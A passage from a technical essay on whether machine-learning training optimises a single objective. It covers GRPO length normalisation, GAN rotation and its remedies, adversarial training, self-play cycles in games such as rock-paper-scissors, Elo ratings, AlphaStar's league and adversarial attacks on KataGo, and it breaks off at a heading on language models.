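| Right, long | 5,000 | 0.85 | −3.36 |
| Wrong, long | 5,000 | 0.10 | −1.40 |

The short right answer gains so much that the logit of the long right answer, which supplies most of the model's accuracy, falls more than the wrong answer's. Accuracy therefore begins to fall from 90%, whereas without the division by length it would rise. Dividing by the standard deviation would change only the speed, because there is only one prompt. The example uses extreme lengths and separate logits, so it shows that accuracy can fall at times, not that it usually does in practice.

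Pang and colleagues come closest to this calculation. They analyse GRPO with clipping and samples from an older policy, and find that dividing each response's contribution by its length adds a term from the covariance between length and the rest of the update. Dividing by a fixed number instead removes this term. They study how fast training converges and do not say whether the update has a potential.

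Other work had already criticised the division by response length for a different reason. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division because it underweights tokens in long responses and inflates response length. A long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one. This fits *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), in which the wrong responses of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's averaging tended to be longer than its right ones.

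DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. With a large group, fresh samples and only a mean baseline, the three choices compare as follows for one prompt:

| Denominator | Expected update | Has a potential? | Raises p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response's own length | ∇E[R/ℓ] − p∇E[1/ℓ] | Not in general | Not always |
| All tokens in the group | ∇p/E[ℓ], up to a constant | Not in general | Yes |
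| A fixed number | ∇p, up to a constant | Yes | Yes |

The choice is often a software default. According to *What Broke & Why*, the training libraries TRL, veRL and Open-R1 combine token losses differently, so the same GRPO recipe gives different results in each. To know what a GRPO run maximises, one therefore has to check this setting as well as the reward.

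## Two networks trained against each other

Unlike policy-gradient training, which has one intended objective, training two networks against each other involves two losses, each of which depends on both networks' weights. We have to examine the joint update to find out whether a single function could replace the two losses.

### The simultaneous gradient

In a differentiable game, several sets of parameters, called players, each have their own smooth loss. Player i changes only its own parameters wᵢ, but its loss ℓᵢ depends on all the players' parameters. The *simultaneous gradient* lists each player's gradient with respect to its own parameters:

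ξ(w) = (∇ℓ₁ with respect to w₁, …, ∇ℓₙ with respect to wₙ)

This is the update field ξ, and training moves along −ξ. The definition hardly restricts the field. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, cites a result that every continuous dynamical system arises from some differentiable game. Such a game can be built by treating each parameter as a separate player whose loss is the integral of its own entry in the field with respect to that parameter.

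The standard example has two players with one parameter each. The first controls x and has the loss xy, and the second controls y and has the loss −xy. The simultaneous gradient is (y, −x), so x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. Then

d(x² + y²)/dt = −2xy + 2xy = 0

and the parameters circle the origin forever. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which no player can lower its own loss by changing only its own parameters. Here both losses are zero at the origin, and they stay zero if only one player moves.

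Finite steps move (x, y) away from the equilibrium. A step of size η takes (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), which multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01 at each step, or about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Ten thousand steps of size 0.01 add up to the same total step size, but the distance grows only 1.65-fold.

Many programs update the players in turn instead. If y moves second and uses the new value of x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays exactly constant, so the parameters move around an ellipse and neither diverge nor converge. When η = 0.1, the ellipse is about 5% longer than it is wide.

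### Potential and Hamiltonian games

Some games, called potential games, have no rotational part, so joint training is ordinary gradient descent on a single function, the potential φ. A game is a potential game whenever all the players have the same loss, and sometimes when their losses conflict, as in the earlier example with potential x² − y².

The economists' original definition, which Letcher and colleagues quote, is broader because it lets each player's loss change by a fixed positive multiple of the change in φ. For example, suppose one player controls a and has the loss L = a²/2 + ab + b², while the other controls b and has the loss 3L. The cross derivatives are 1 and 3, so the update fails the symmetry test. But the second player moves down the same function three times as fast, so training is natural gradient descent on L in a constant metric.

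A Nash equilibrium of a potential game can be a bad place for training to stop. If both players have the loss xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can lower the loss by moving alone. But it is also a saddle of the shared loss, and increasing x while decreasing y lowers the loss without limit. Letcher and colleagues conclude that stable rest points are a better target for training than Nash equilibria.

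In a Hamiltonian game, where the Jacobian J is antisymmetric everywhere, training conserves ½‖ξ‖², because its rate of change, −ξ · Jξ, is zero. In the xy example this quantity is ½(x² + y²). Gradient descent on ½‖ξ‖² would lead straight to the equilibrium. Most games, however, are neither potential nor Hamiltonian. A Hamiltonian game must have a constant Jacobian, as the calculation on splitting the Jacobian showed, and this rules out almost any game between neural networks.

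### Generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator turns random numbers into data, usually images, and the discriminator scores images to separate real ones from generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify more accurately and the generator to make its images harder to classify.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce this to two parameters in a model they call the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the number 0, and the generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator gives an input x the score ψx, with positive scores for generated data. The generator minimises, and the discriminator maximises,

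L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The discriminator's slope ψ rises, which pushes θ towards the data. The slope is steepest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots and the process repeats on the other side. Mescheder and colleagues prove that θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the two parameters move in a circle, as in the xy example, but at a varying speed.

This model also explains why a GAN's losses are a poor guide to the quality of its output. L is −1.39 at the equilibrium, and it passes through that value four times in each lap. The generator matches the data exactly on two of those passes. On the other two it is as far from the data as it ever gets, but the discriminator has zero slope and can't detect the error. Each network's loss depends on the current state of the other, so a network may have a good loss only because the other is doing badly.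 Letcher and colleagues mention the inception score, an automatic rating of generated images, as a substitute, but don't think it replaces looking at samples.

### Two readings of a minimax problem

Researchers often write GAN training as the problem of minimising over θ the maximum over ψ of L(θ, ψ). If we solve the inner problem completely before every outer step, the outer player has a loss of its own,

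V(θ) = max over ψ of L(θ, ψ)

Let ψ\*(θ) be the maximising ψ. By the chain rule, the gradient of V is the partial gradient of L with respect to θ, plus a term for the movement of ψ\*. That second term contains the derivative of L with respect to ψ, which is zero at an interior maximum. So

∇V(θ) = ∇L with respect to θ, taken at ψ = ψ\*(θ)

Danskin's theorem extends this to inner problems with constraints. It requires a closed and bounded set of choices for ψ, a continuous gradient and a unique maximiser. Under these conditions, a stop-gradient on ψ\* does not change the outer player's gradient, so the outer player performs true gradient descent on V.

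V can rise during training if both players update at the same time. Suppose x minimises L = xy − y²/2 and y maximises it. For a given x, L is largest at y = x, so V = x²/2. If y is kept at this maximum, x falls smoothly to zero. If x and y instead start at (1, 0) and move at the same rate, they spiral into the origin. x overshoots to −0.16, so V reaches zero and then rises again.

Even when the inner maximum is solved, V can fail to give the generator a direction to move in. In the Dirac-GAN without any penalty, L approaches −0.69 as the discriminator's slope grows, for every θ except 0, where L is −1.39. V is therefore flat everywhere except for a drop at θ = 0.

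Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *GANs beyond divergence minimization*, argues against the common view that GAN training minimises a divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero only when they agree. One argument is that the discriminator is no longer optimal after each generator step. This is true, but Danskin's theorem requires an optimal discriminator only when the generator takes its step. The more serious problem is that practitioners rarely train the discriminator to optimality. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that the best face generator of the time used one discriminator update per generator update.

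Another of the paper's arguments is that the generator's usual loss isn't a divergence. In the most common version, called non-saturating, the discriminator's output D is the probability that an image is real, and the generator minimises the average of −log D over its own images. With D frozen, this average is indeed not a divergence. But the optimal D is p/(p + q), where p and q are the probability densities of real and generated images. Substituting it into the generator's update and integrating gives the gradient of

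2 KL(½P + ½Q ‖ P)

where P and Q are the two distributions. This is a divergence, so with an optimal discriminator the generator would descend one after all, provided that P and Q overlap enough for it to be finite and smooth. In practice the discriminator isn't optimal, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments suggest that this matters little. Most of the generator losses in the paper, divergences or not, gave images of similar quality on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

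### Training classifiers against attacks

An image classifier's output can change when each pixel changes by an amount too small to notice. Adversarial training counters this by training on altered images. For each image x, an attack searches for the change δ that raises the classifier's loss the most, with no entry of δ larger than ε in magnitude. The classifier then takes a gradient step on x + δ with δ held fixed.

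Adversarial training is much closer to minimising a single loss than GAN training is. The attack starts afresh on every batch, so only the classifier's parameters are trained. If the attack always found the worst perturbation δ, training would be gradient descent on the classifier's worst-case loss.

In practice, attacks take only a few steps. A common one moves each pixel up or down according to the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to that pixel. If the attack takes a single step of small size ε, the classifier's update is, to first order, a gradient step on the sum of the ordinary loss and ε times the total of the absolute values of those derivatives. Training then flattens the loss at the original image but may not lower it further away.

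The symmetry test can miss the lack of a potential when the update field has a jump. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and a change δ between −1 and 1 raises its loss by aδ + bδ³. A single sign step of length 1 from δ = 0 lands on 1 if a is positive and on −1 if a is negative, so the update field is (1, 1) on one side of the line a = 0 and (−1, −1) on the other. Its Jacobian is zero on both sides, and therefore symmetric wherever it exists. But the work done round the rectangle with corners (−1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1) is 2, so the field has no potential.

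Training starts at a = −0.1 and b = 1. The attack sets δ = −1, which lowers the loss by 0.9, whereas δ = 1 would raise it by 0.9. Training moves a up to zero and b up to 1.1, after which a stays near zero. The worst-case increase in the loss therefore rises from 0.9 to 1.1. Training against the exact inner maximum would have reduced it to zero. A random starting point for the attack would help, since at the initial parameters the slope a + 3bδ² is positive at about 82% of starting points.

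### Letcher's theorem

Every smooth loss that goes to infinity in all directions has a lowest point, and gradient descent with suitable steps can't cycle on it. Letcher proves that no algorithm can extend this guarantee to games, even those with two players whose interaction is zero-sum.

In Letcher's game each player has one parameter. Terms such as x⁶/6 make both losses go to infinity whenever the parameters do, −x²/2 and −y²/2 make both losses curve downward at the origin, and xy and −xy add rotation. The origin is the game's only critical point, meaning the only point where ξ is zero. It is a strict maximum, at which the symmetric half of the Jacobian has only negative eigenvalues, so each player could lower its own loss by moving in either direction.

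Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only at critical points and, with suitable settings, almost never converges to a strict maximum. In this game, a reasonable algorithm either sends both players' losses to infinity or keeps the parameters within bounds without ever converging.

A second game of Letcher's, which is fully zero-sum, is simple enough to analyse by hand. The first player's loss is

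xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

and the second player's is its negative. Write r² = x² + y². Under simultaneous gradient flow,

½ dr²/dt = r² − (x⁴ + y⁴)

Since x⁴ + y⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴, the distance r increases when it is below 1 and decreases when it is above √2. Every path that doesn't start at the origin therefore approaches or enters the ring between r = 1 and r = √2. The ring contains no rest point, so in two dimensions the path must approach a closed orbit. Letcher proves that if step sizes and coefficients are small enough, simultaneous and alternating gradient descent almost surely fail to converge in this game, as do the remedies for rotation described below that change the update rule.

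These algorithms therefore have no *measure of progress* here, meaning a continuous function, bounded below, that falls at every step until training stops. Adding a rest point that attracts nearby paths wouldn't necessarily help, because Letcher also constructs games whose only critical point is a strict minimum with a region of attraction so small that a reasonable algorithm fails to reach it with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

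These results rule out a guarantee for all games, but they don't show that GANs cycle. Letcher built the two-parameter games for the proof. Networks with millions of parameters may have rest points that attract training from large regions of parameter space. Letcher leaves open whether such cycles occur in GANs or in reinforcement learning with several agents.

### What the remedies do to the rotation

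Researchers have proposed many changes to the simultaneous gradient. The table shows several of them applied to the xy game with a step of 0.1. J is the Jacobian and A is its rotational part. In the last row, the second player's loss includes an extra term, y²/2.

| Method | Update field | Change in distance from the equilibrium per step |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient | ξ | +0.50% |
| Learning rates of 0.05 and 0.2 | ξ, with each entry rescaled | +0.50% on average |
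| Extragradient | ξ, evaluated one step ahead | −0.50% |
| Optimistic gradient | 2ξ minus the previous ξ | −0.51% |
| Symplectic gradient adjustment, λ = 1 | ξ + λAᵀξ | −9.4% |
| Consensus optimisation, γ = 1 | ξ + γJᵀξ | −9.4% |
| Penalty on the second player | ξ + (0, y) | −4.6% on average |

The successful methods all add a pull towards the equilibrium in this game but keep the rotation. Extragradient, for example, takes a trial step, computes ξ there, and applies it from the original point. In the xy game this gives the field (y + ηx, −x + ηy), which is the original rotation plus η times the vector away from the origin. The parameters move along minus this field, so they spiral inwards and get about 145 times closer to the origin in 1,000 steps. The optimistic gradient achieves nearly the same result with one new gradient per step, because the change in ξ since the last step shows which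 way ξ is turning.

Consensus optimisation, from *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), adds a multiple of Jᵀξ, the gradient of ½‖ξ‖². The Jacobian of a gradient is symmetric, so the added term leaves the rotational part unchanged in every game. In the paper's GAN experiments, the losses fluctuated strongly under alternating updates but stayed almost constant with consensus optimisation.

Consensus optimisation can converge to bad rest points, because ½‖ξ‖² is lowest at every rest point. Letcher and colleagues show that when two players share a loss with a single maximum, consensus optimisation converges to that maximum if γ is large enough. The same happens in Letcher's zero-sum game, where the origin is a strict maximum that repels nearby parameters with strength 1. Consensus optimisation adds a pull of 2γ towards the origin, so nearby parameters converge to it for any γ above ½.

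Letcher and colleagues propose symplectic gradient adjustment, which uses only the rotational part, so it changes nothing in a potential game. Its benefit is clearest when the pull toward equilibrium is weak and the rotation is strong. For example, with the losses x²/2 + 10xy and y²/2 − 10xy, gradient flow converges, but simultaneous gradient descent diverges at any step above 2/101, about 0.02. Without the 10xy terms, it would converge at any step below 2. Letcher and colleagues tried steps of 0.01, 0.032 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent converged very slowly at 0.01 and diverged at the two larger steps. Their method converged faster at 0.01 and 0.032, and began to overshoot only at 0.1.

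With λ = 1, the adjusted field in this game is (101x, 101y), so the method cancels the rotation here. A single step of size 1/101 reaches the equilibrium, while a plain gradient step of the same size would reduce the distance to it by 0.5%.

The adjustment can also pull training into a weakly unstable point if the rotation around that point is strong. Letcher and colleagues therefore choose the sign of λ at each step with a test that needs little extra computation. They prove that, with small steps and small λ, the method avoids rest points where the Jacobian has an eigenvalue with a negative real part.

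Two small GAN problems allow a comparison of the methods. The first uses data from 16 Gaussian clusters on a 4 × 4 grid, and both networks have six layers of 384 units. With simultaneous gradient descent, the generator produced only some of the clusters and later jumped between them. With symplectic gradient adjustment, it learned all 16 within 8,000 steps, and consensus optimisation did about as well. The second uses data from a single Gaussian in 75 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. An ordinary GAN learned the spread in one direction and almost none in the other 74, whereas a GAN trained with the adjustment learned all 75, with variances between 0.6 and 1.5. Both problems are far easier than generating photographs, and the first comparison is less reliable because the learning rates were chosen by eye from the results of a search.

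Giving the two players different learning rates does not make the xy game converge. The parameters follow ellipses instead of circles, and the growth per step depends only on the product of the two rates. Mescheder and colleagues also found no benefit in the Dirac-GAN. A higher learning rate for the discriminator helps if its own loss is curved, as in the earlier example with L = xy − y²/2. If y's learning rate there is more than four times x's, the Jacobian has only real eigenvalues and the circling stops. Player y then stays close to its best response, so x approximately descends V.

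Gradient penalties supply this curvature. They charge the discriminator for the squared slope of its score with respect to the input image. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ, so the penalty is (γ/2)ψ² and the update field near the equilibrium has a Jacobian with rows (0, ½) and (−½, γ). Its eigenvalues are

γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼)

Any positive γ makes training converge locally. At the critical value γ = 1 the eigenvalues are real, so Mescheder and colleagues describe the field as locally free of rotation. But the rotational part of the Jacobian still has entries of ±½, as it does without the penalty. The Jacobian also isn't diagonalisable at this value, so no metric that is continuous at the equilibrium makes training steepest descent on a twice-differentiable function. For γ above 1, a suitable metric exists for the linearised motion, so training near the equilibrium is scalar-reducible in the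 weak sense to first order.

For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove local convergence when the penalty applies only to real images or only to generated ones. They assume that the generator can match the data exactly, training starts close enough to a solution, and the networks meet some regularity conditions. Earlier proofs needed no penalty but assumed that the data spread smoothly over the whole input space, which describes photographs poorly. When Mescheder and colleagues trained on ImageNet and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels without a penalty, the generator soon produced only a narrow range of images. Training stayed stable with the penalty on real images.

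Results in the Dirac-GAN don't always carry over to practice. WGAN-GP, a popular GAN whose penalty pushes the slope towards 1 instead of 0, fails to converge there. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that it still works well on real images, and leave the reason open.

### Rotation in real GANs

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for rotation in trained GANs. They trained a non-saturating GAN and a WGAN-GP on each of three datasets: a mixture of two Gaussians, handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Full-batch gradient descent was unstable even on the mixture, so they used extragradient for the mixture and a version of Adam with the same look-ahead step for the image datasets.

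One measurement, which needs only first derivatives, follows a straight line from the initial weights to the best weights of the run. At points along the line, it gives the cosine of the angle between the line and the update field. If the updates only pull the weights toward the rest point, the cosine changes sign abruptly as the line passes that point. If they only rotate the weights around it, the cosine is near zero except for a bump close to the rest point. Every GAN tested showed a bump, usually combined with a change of sign.

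The other measurement is the set of largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the best weights. Many had large imaginary parts. In the non-saturating GAN they clustered near the imaginary axis, where rotation dominates, while in WGAN-GP they extended further towards positive real values. If the best weights are rest points, Bárta's test rules out steepest descent in any metric that is continuous there. However, these eigenvalues are for the field without Adam's rescaling, which would change them.

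Berard and colleagues also examined each network's own loss with the other network frozen. The generator was always at a saddle point rather than a minimum, and so was the discriminator in the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10. These points are therefore not Nash equilibria, yet the generator produced good images.

A point like this can be stable under joint training. Let one player minimise and the other maximise

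L = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²

With y frozen at 0, the origin is a maximum of the first player's loss. But the parameters still spiral in towards the origin when both players train, because the Jacobian of the joint update, with rows (−1, 2) and (−2, 2), has eigenvalues ½ ± 1.32i. Whenever x moves away, the update to y changes the slope that x follows. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle, which stays in the middle if the saddle rotates fast enough.

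The evidence that real GANs reach stable points is weaker than the evidence for rotation. Stability requires every eigenvalue of the joint Jacobian to have a positive real part, but Berard and colleagues computed only the largest ones. Ruling out a Nash equilibrium is easier, because it takes only one clearly negative eigenvalue of the generator's own matrix of second derivatives. They also chose the best weights of each run instead of the last, and some of those points were unstable although the images were about as good. The experiments date from 2019 and use small images, so they provide little evidence about how stable the larger GANs of 2025 and 2026 are.

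## Self-play and populations of agents

In self-play, one network plays both sides of a game, whereas a GAN has two networks with separate weights. The network trains against a copy of itself or against versions saved earlier in the run. Its opponent changes whenever its weights do, so the objective changes too.

### Improving against a copy

Let φ(v, w) be the average score of an agent with weights v against an agent with weights w, for example its probability of winning minus ½. In a symmetric zero-sum game φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v), so every agent scores zero against its own copy. At each step, the program freezes the opponent at the current weights θ and changes the learner's weights to raise its score. The update field is

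F(θ) = the gradient of φ(v, w) with respect to v, taken at v = w = θ

and training moves along +F. The stop-gradient on the opponent is essential here. Since φ(θ, θ) is zero for every θ, differentiating through both copies would give no update at all.

The Jacobian of F is the sum of a symmetric matrix with entries ∂²φ/∂vᵢ∂vⱼ and an antisymmetric matrix with entries ∂²φ/∂vᵢ∂wⱼ. The second is antisymmetric because swapping the players changes the sign of φ. It is therefore the rotational part of the Jacobian, and it measures how much the best direction of improvement depends on the opponent. Self-play follows a gradient field exactly when this matrix is zero at every θ.

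*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the two extremes. In a transitive game, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) for some rating function f. The mixed derivatives vanish and F = ∇f, so self-play is gradient ascent on the rating. In the paper's disc game, agents are points in a disc and φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The update field is (θ₂, −θ₁), which moves the agent in circles, as in the xy game. A small step of size η scores η‖θ‖² against the previous agent, so each new agent beats its predecessor, but the sequence makes no overall progress.

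### Rock-paper-scissors

The simplest example is an agent playing rock-paper-scissors that always switches to the best response to its last move. Starting from rock, it switches to paper, then to scissors, and after three updates it is back at rock, even though each move beats the one before it.

Smaller updates don't cure this. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and a win scores 1 and a loss −1. Exponential weights, a standard learning rule, raises the logit of each action at a rate equal to the action's current payoff. Against a copy of itself, the agent then changes as follows:

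dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r)

The logarithm of the product rps changes at the rate (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r) = 0, so the product is constant. An agent that starts at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) passes through (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and then (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), returns to its starting point, and repeats the cycle.

This problem does have a suitable loss, the *exploitability* of a policy, which is the score of the best response to it. Exploitability is a fixed function of the policy and is zero only at the equilibrium, where each action has probability one third. But self-play doesn't minimise it. On the orbit above, exploitability oscillates between about 0.20 and 0.42 forever.

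With finite steps the agent gets worse. Each step multiplies each of r, p and s by e^(η × its payoff), then divides by their new total, Z. The payoffs sum to zero, so the step divides the product rps by Z³. Z is above 1 except at the equilibrium, so the product falls at every step, and the agent drifts towards policies that almost never play one of the three actions. The product is therefore a function that training always decreases, but a lower value means a worse player.

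### Recurrence and averages

The same behaviour occurs in a wide class of games and learning rules. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who follow the regularised leader. Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far, then chooses the policy that maximises the expected total minus a convex penalty. One choice of penalty gives exponential weights.

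They prove that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, play in continuous time is recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. The proof uses the differences between the actions' accumulated payoffs. The motion preserves volume in the space of these differences because a player's payoffs don't depend on that player's own policy. A conserved quantity, which generalises the product rps, keeps the differences bounded. Recurrence then follows from Poincaré's recurrence theorem. The result holds even if the two players use different penalties.

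If some action appears in no equilibrium, training makes partial progress. Suppose we add a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors, forfeiting, which loses to the other three. Under exponential weights, the odds of forfeiting shrink by a factor of e per unit of time, while the relative shares of rock, paper and scissors keep cycling. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that, in general, actions that no equilibrium uses disappear, and play among the rest never settles unless the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises there.

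The average policy does better than the current one. Dividing the equation for dr/dt by r and integrating shows that rock's average payoff up to time t is

(log r(t) − log r(0))/t

with matching formulas for paper and scissors. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, so this is also what rock would earn against the agent's time-averaged policy. From (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), no action can earn more than log 5/t, which is 0.016 at t = 100. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a similar 1/t bound on regret, the gap between what a player earned and what its best fixed policy would have earned, for the whole family of rules.

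Using this guarantee with neural networks means saving many checkpoints and picking one at random for each game, or training another network to imitate the mixture. Averaging the checkpoints' weights is a different operation and has no such guarantee. The guarantee is much weaker outside zero-sum games, where Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result that no-regret players may play only actions that are strictly worse than some alternative.

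Sampling adds another difficulty. According to Legacci and colleagues, ordinary exponential weights diverges in discrete time in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the actions. An "optimistic" version, similar to the optimistic gradient in the xy game, converges quickly when the players receive exact payoffs but diverges when they don't, and a self-play program usually receives only the result of each game.

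### What a rating leaves out

Developers often track self-play with Elo ratings. Elo gives each player i a number rᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ is the same function as in the policy-gradient examples. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) notes that Elo's update after each match is a gradient step on a log loss, so fitting the ratings is ordinary loss minimisation even when the players' own training is not. But rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds for every pairing, although each has a certain winner.

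Any table of results splits into ratings and cycles. Let Aᵢⱼ be the probability that i beats j, minus ½, and let rᵢ now be the average of row i. Then

Aᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + Cᵢⱼ

where every row of C sums to zero, so whatever a player gains against some opponents in C it loses against others. The split is unique. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* applies it to the logarithms of the odds, which suit Elo better but become infinite when one player always wins.

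Three Go programs give a real example: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, a version with a policy network, and an older program called Zen. The value version won 70% of its games against the policy version, the policy version won all its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. The row averages are 0.033 for the value version, 0.1 for the policy version and −0.133 for Zen.

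| Pairing | Observed win rate of the first | Prediction from row averages | Cyclic part | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value version v. policy version | 0.70 | 0.43 | +0.27 | 0.41 |
| Policy version v. Zen | 1.00 | 0.73 | +0.27 | 0.67 |
| Zen v. value version | 0.60 | 0.33 | +0.27 | 0.42 |

The second and third numeric columns add up to the first. The cyclic part accounts for 71% of the sum of squares of A, and both sets of ratings give the wrong favourite in two pairings out of three. The Elo column comes from Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, who fitted the ratings to eight programs. When they gave each program two extra numbers to describe a cycle, the predictions became 0.72, 0.98 and 0.55.

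Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. In this table the policy version has the highest row average, but if the pool held three copies of it instead of one, the value version would come first, even though each version played exactly as before. Ratings are even less reliable when each checkpoint is rated only against its predecessor. If each one beats its predecessor 75% of the time, the rating rises by 191 points per checkpoint, even if the run is cycling through the same three strategies.

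A poor fit doesn't prove that a cycle exists. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, call a game transitive if the players can be ranked so that each is favoured to beat everyone below. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with probability 0.55, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability 0.95. There is no cycle, yet C is non-zero and Elo ranks player 2 first because it beats player 3 so often. Establishing a cycle requires the win rates themselves, and in the Go table all three are above one half, so those players do form a cycle.

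*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) criticises an earlier claim that Elo fails in cyclic games for lacking both a proof and a precise definition of failure. The objection is fair, since Elo ratings can minimise their loss and still predict the wrong winner.

### How cyclic are real games?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends because few strategies are excellent and few lose to everything.

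"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can contain enormous cycles among strategies of middling skill, with each strategy beating the next. If each player can send n bits through its moves before the result is settled, any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down) can occur. In the proof, both players signal their identities with their opening moves, look up who is supposed to win, and play to that result. In Go, placing stones on half the board conveys at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody who wanted to win would play these strategies, so the existence of long cycles is only weak evidence that training runs into them.

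The experiments bear more directly on training. For small games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents per game from search programs of different depths, including some that tried to lose. They found the mixture of agents that forms an equilibrium, removed those agents as the top layer, and repeated this with the rest. The layers at middling skill contained the most agents. The top layers may be smaller partly because of how the agents were sampled, since deeper search leaves fewer moves to chance. The size of a layer is the number of agents in it, so it doesn't measure the share of results that is cyclic.

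Human game records also show less cycling among strong players. *JiangJun* (2023) used more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most cyclic play in the middle of the skill range. Bertrand and colleagues studied 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. Among pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the main component of the results was fully transitive. The StarCraft II results were less transitive, but they conclude that both games are transitive in these data. Their method extracts the largest component of the table of results, so smaller cyclic components can remain.

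### AlphaStar's league

In self-play, an agent that learns to beat its latest opponent can lose the ability to beat earlier ones. Bertrand and colleagues report that the team behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, found self-play "more forgetful" in that game. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league, where agents also played against previous members. Some members, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the others.

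A game with two levels of skill shows why a pool of opponents helps. Each level has its own rock, paper and scissors, and every upper-level strategy beats every lower-level one. An agent that only has to beat its predecessor can cycle through the lower-level strategies forever. If the pool contains all three of them, anything that beats the whole pool must come from the upper level. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their simulations on sampled games, small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough in a game that follows Elo's formula, but no population size stopped the cycling in the disc game.

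While the pool and the frequency of each opponent stay fixed, an agent has an ordinary scalar objective, its average score against that mixture. The objective changes whenever the pool gains a member or the mixture changes. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues suggest measuring the pool instead of the agent. They score one pool against another with each using its best mixture of members. By this measure, rock alone loses to paper alone, but a pool containing rock, paper and scissors never scores below zero against any other pool. Adding a member can't lower a pool's score against a fixed rival, so the measure doesn't cycle as the pool grows, but it doesn't identify which single agent to deploy.

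Training against the pool's equilibrium mixture did far better than self-play in tests on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited resources among several contests, and on a continuous version of the game. A variant that encouraged each agent to build on its strengths and ignore its weaknesses did better still.

The final AlphaStar league of 900 agents also has a spinning-top shape, but Czarnecki and colleagues warn that this shape reflects the league more than the game. The earliest agents look as if they were trying to lose, because the league trained all later agents to beat them and never trained them to defend themselves. A low rating in such a pool therefore partly reflects how early an agent was created.

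### Attacks on Go programs

A single rating can miss a Go program's weakness against particular opponents. KataGo, which was trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained specifically to beat it. The most successful uses a "cyclic" attack, named after a ring-shaped group of stones, not a cycle of strategies. It can beat KataGo even when KataGo's search makes 10⁷ visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and, without a computer's help, convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

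KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a version from May 2024, after further training of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned an earlier attacker, which then won 56% of its games against the defended program at 65,536 visits per move. The original attack had done better against an undefended version, so the defence reduced the weakness but didn't remove it. More search by the defender lowered the attackers' win rates, though by less for some attackers than for others.

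These results are better understood as measurements of exploitability than of overall strength. A single rating could explain them only by placing the attacker above KataGo, and it would then predict that the attacker also beats everyone KataGo beats. That is implausible, because the human expert had learned one plan against one kind of opponent. If an attacker wins 56% of its games, the program's exploitability is at least six percentage points above an even score. A failed attack would prove much less, because a better attacker might exist. Self-play had made KataGo very good against opponents like itself, but its rating could not reveal a weakness to strategies that never came up in training.

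### Cyclic preferences in language models

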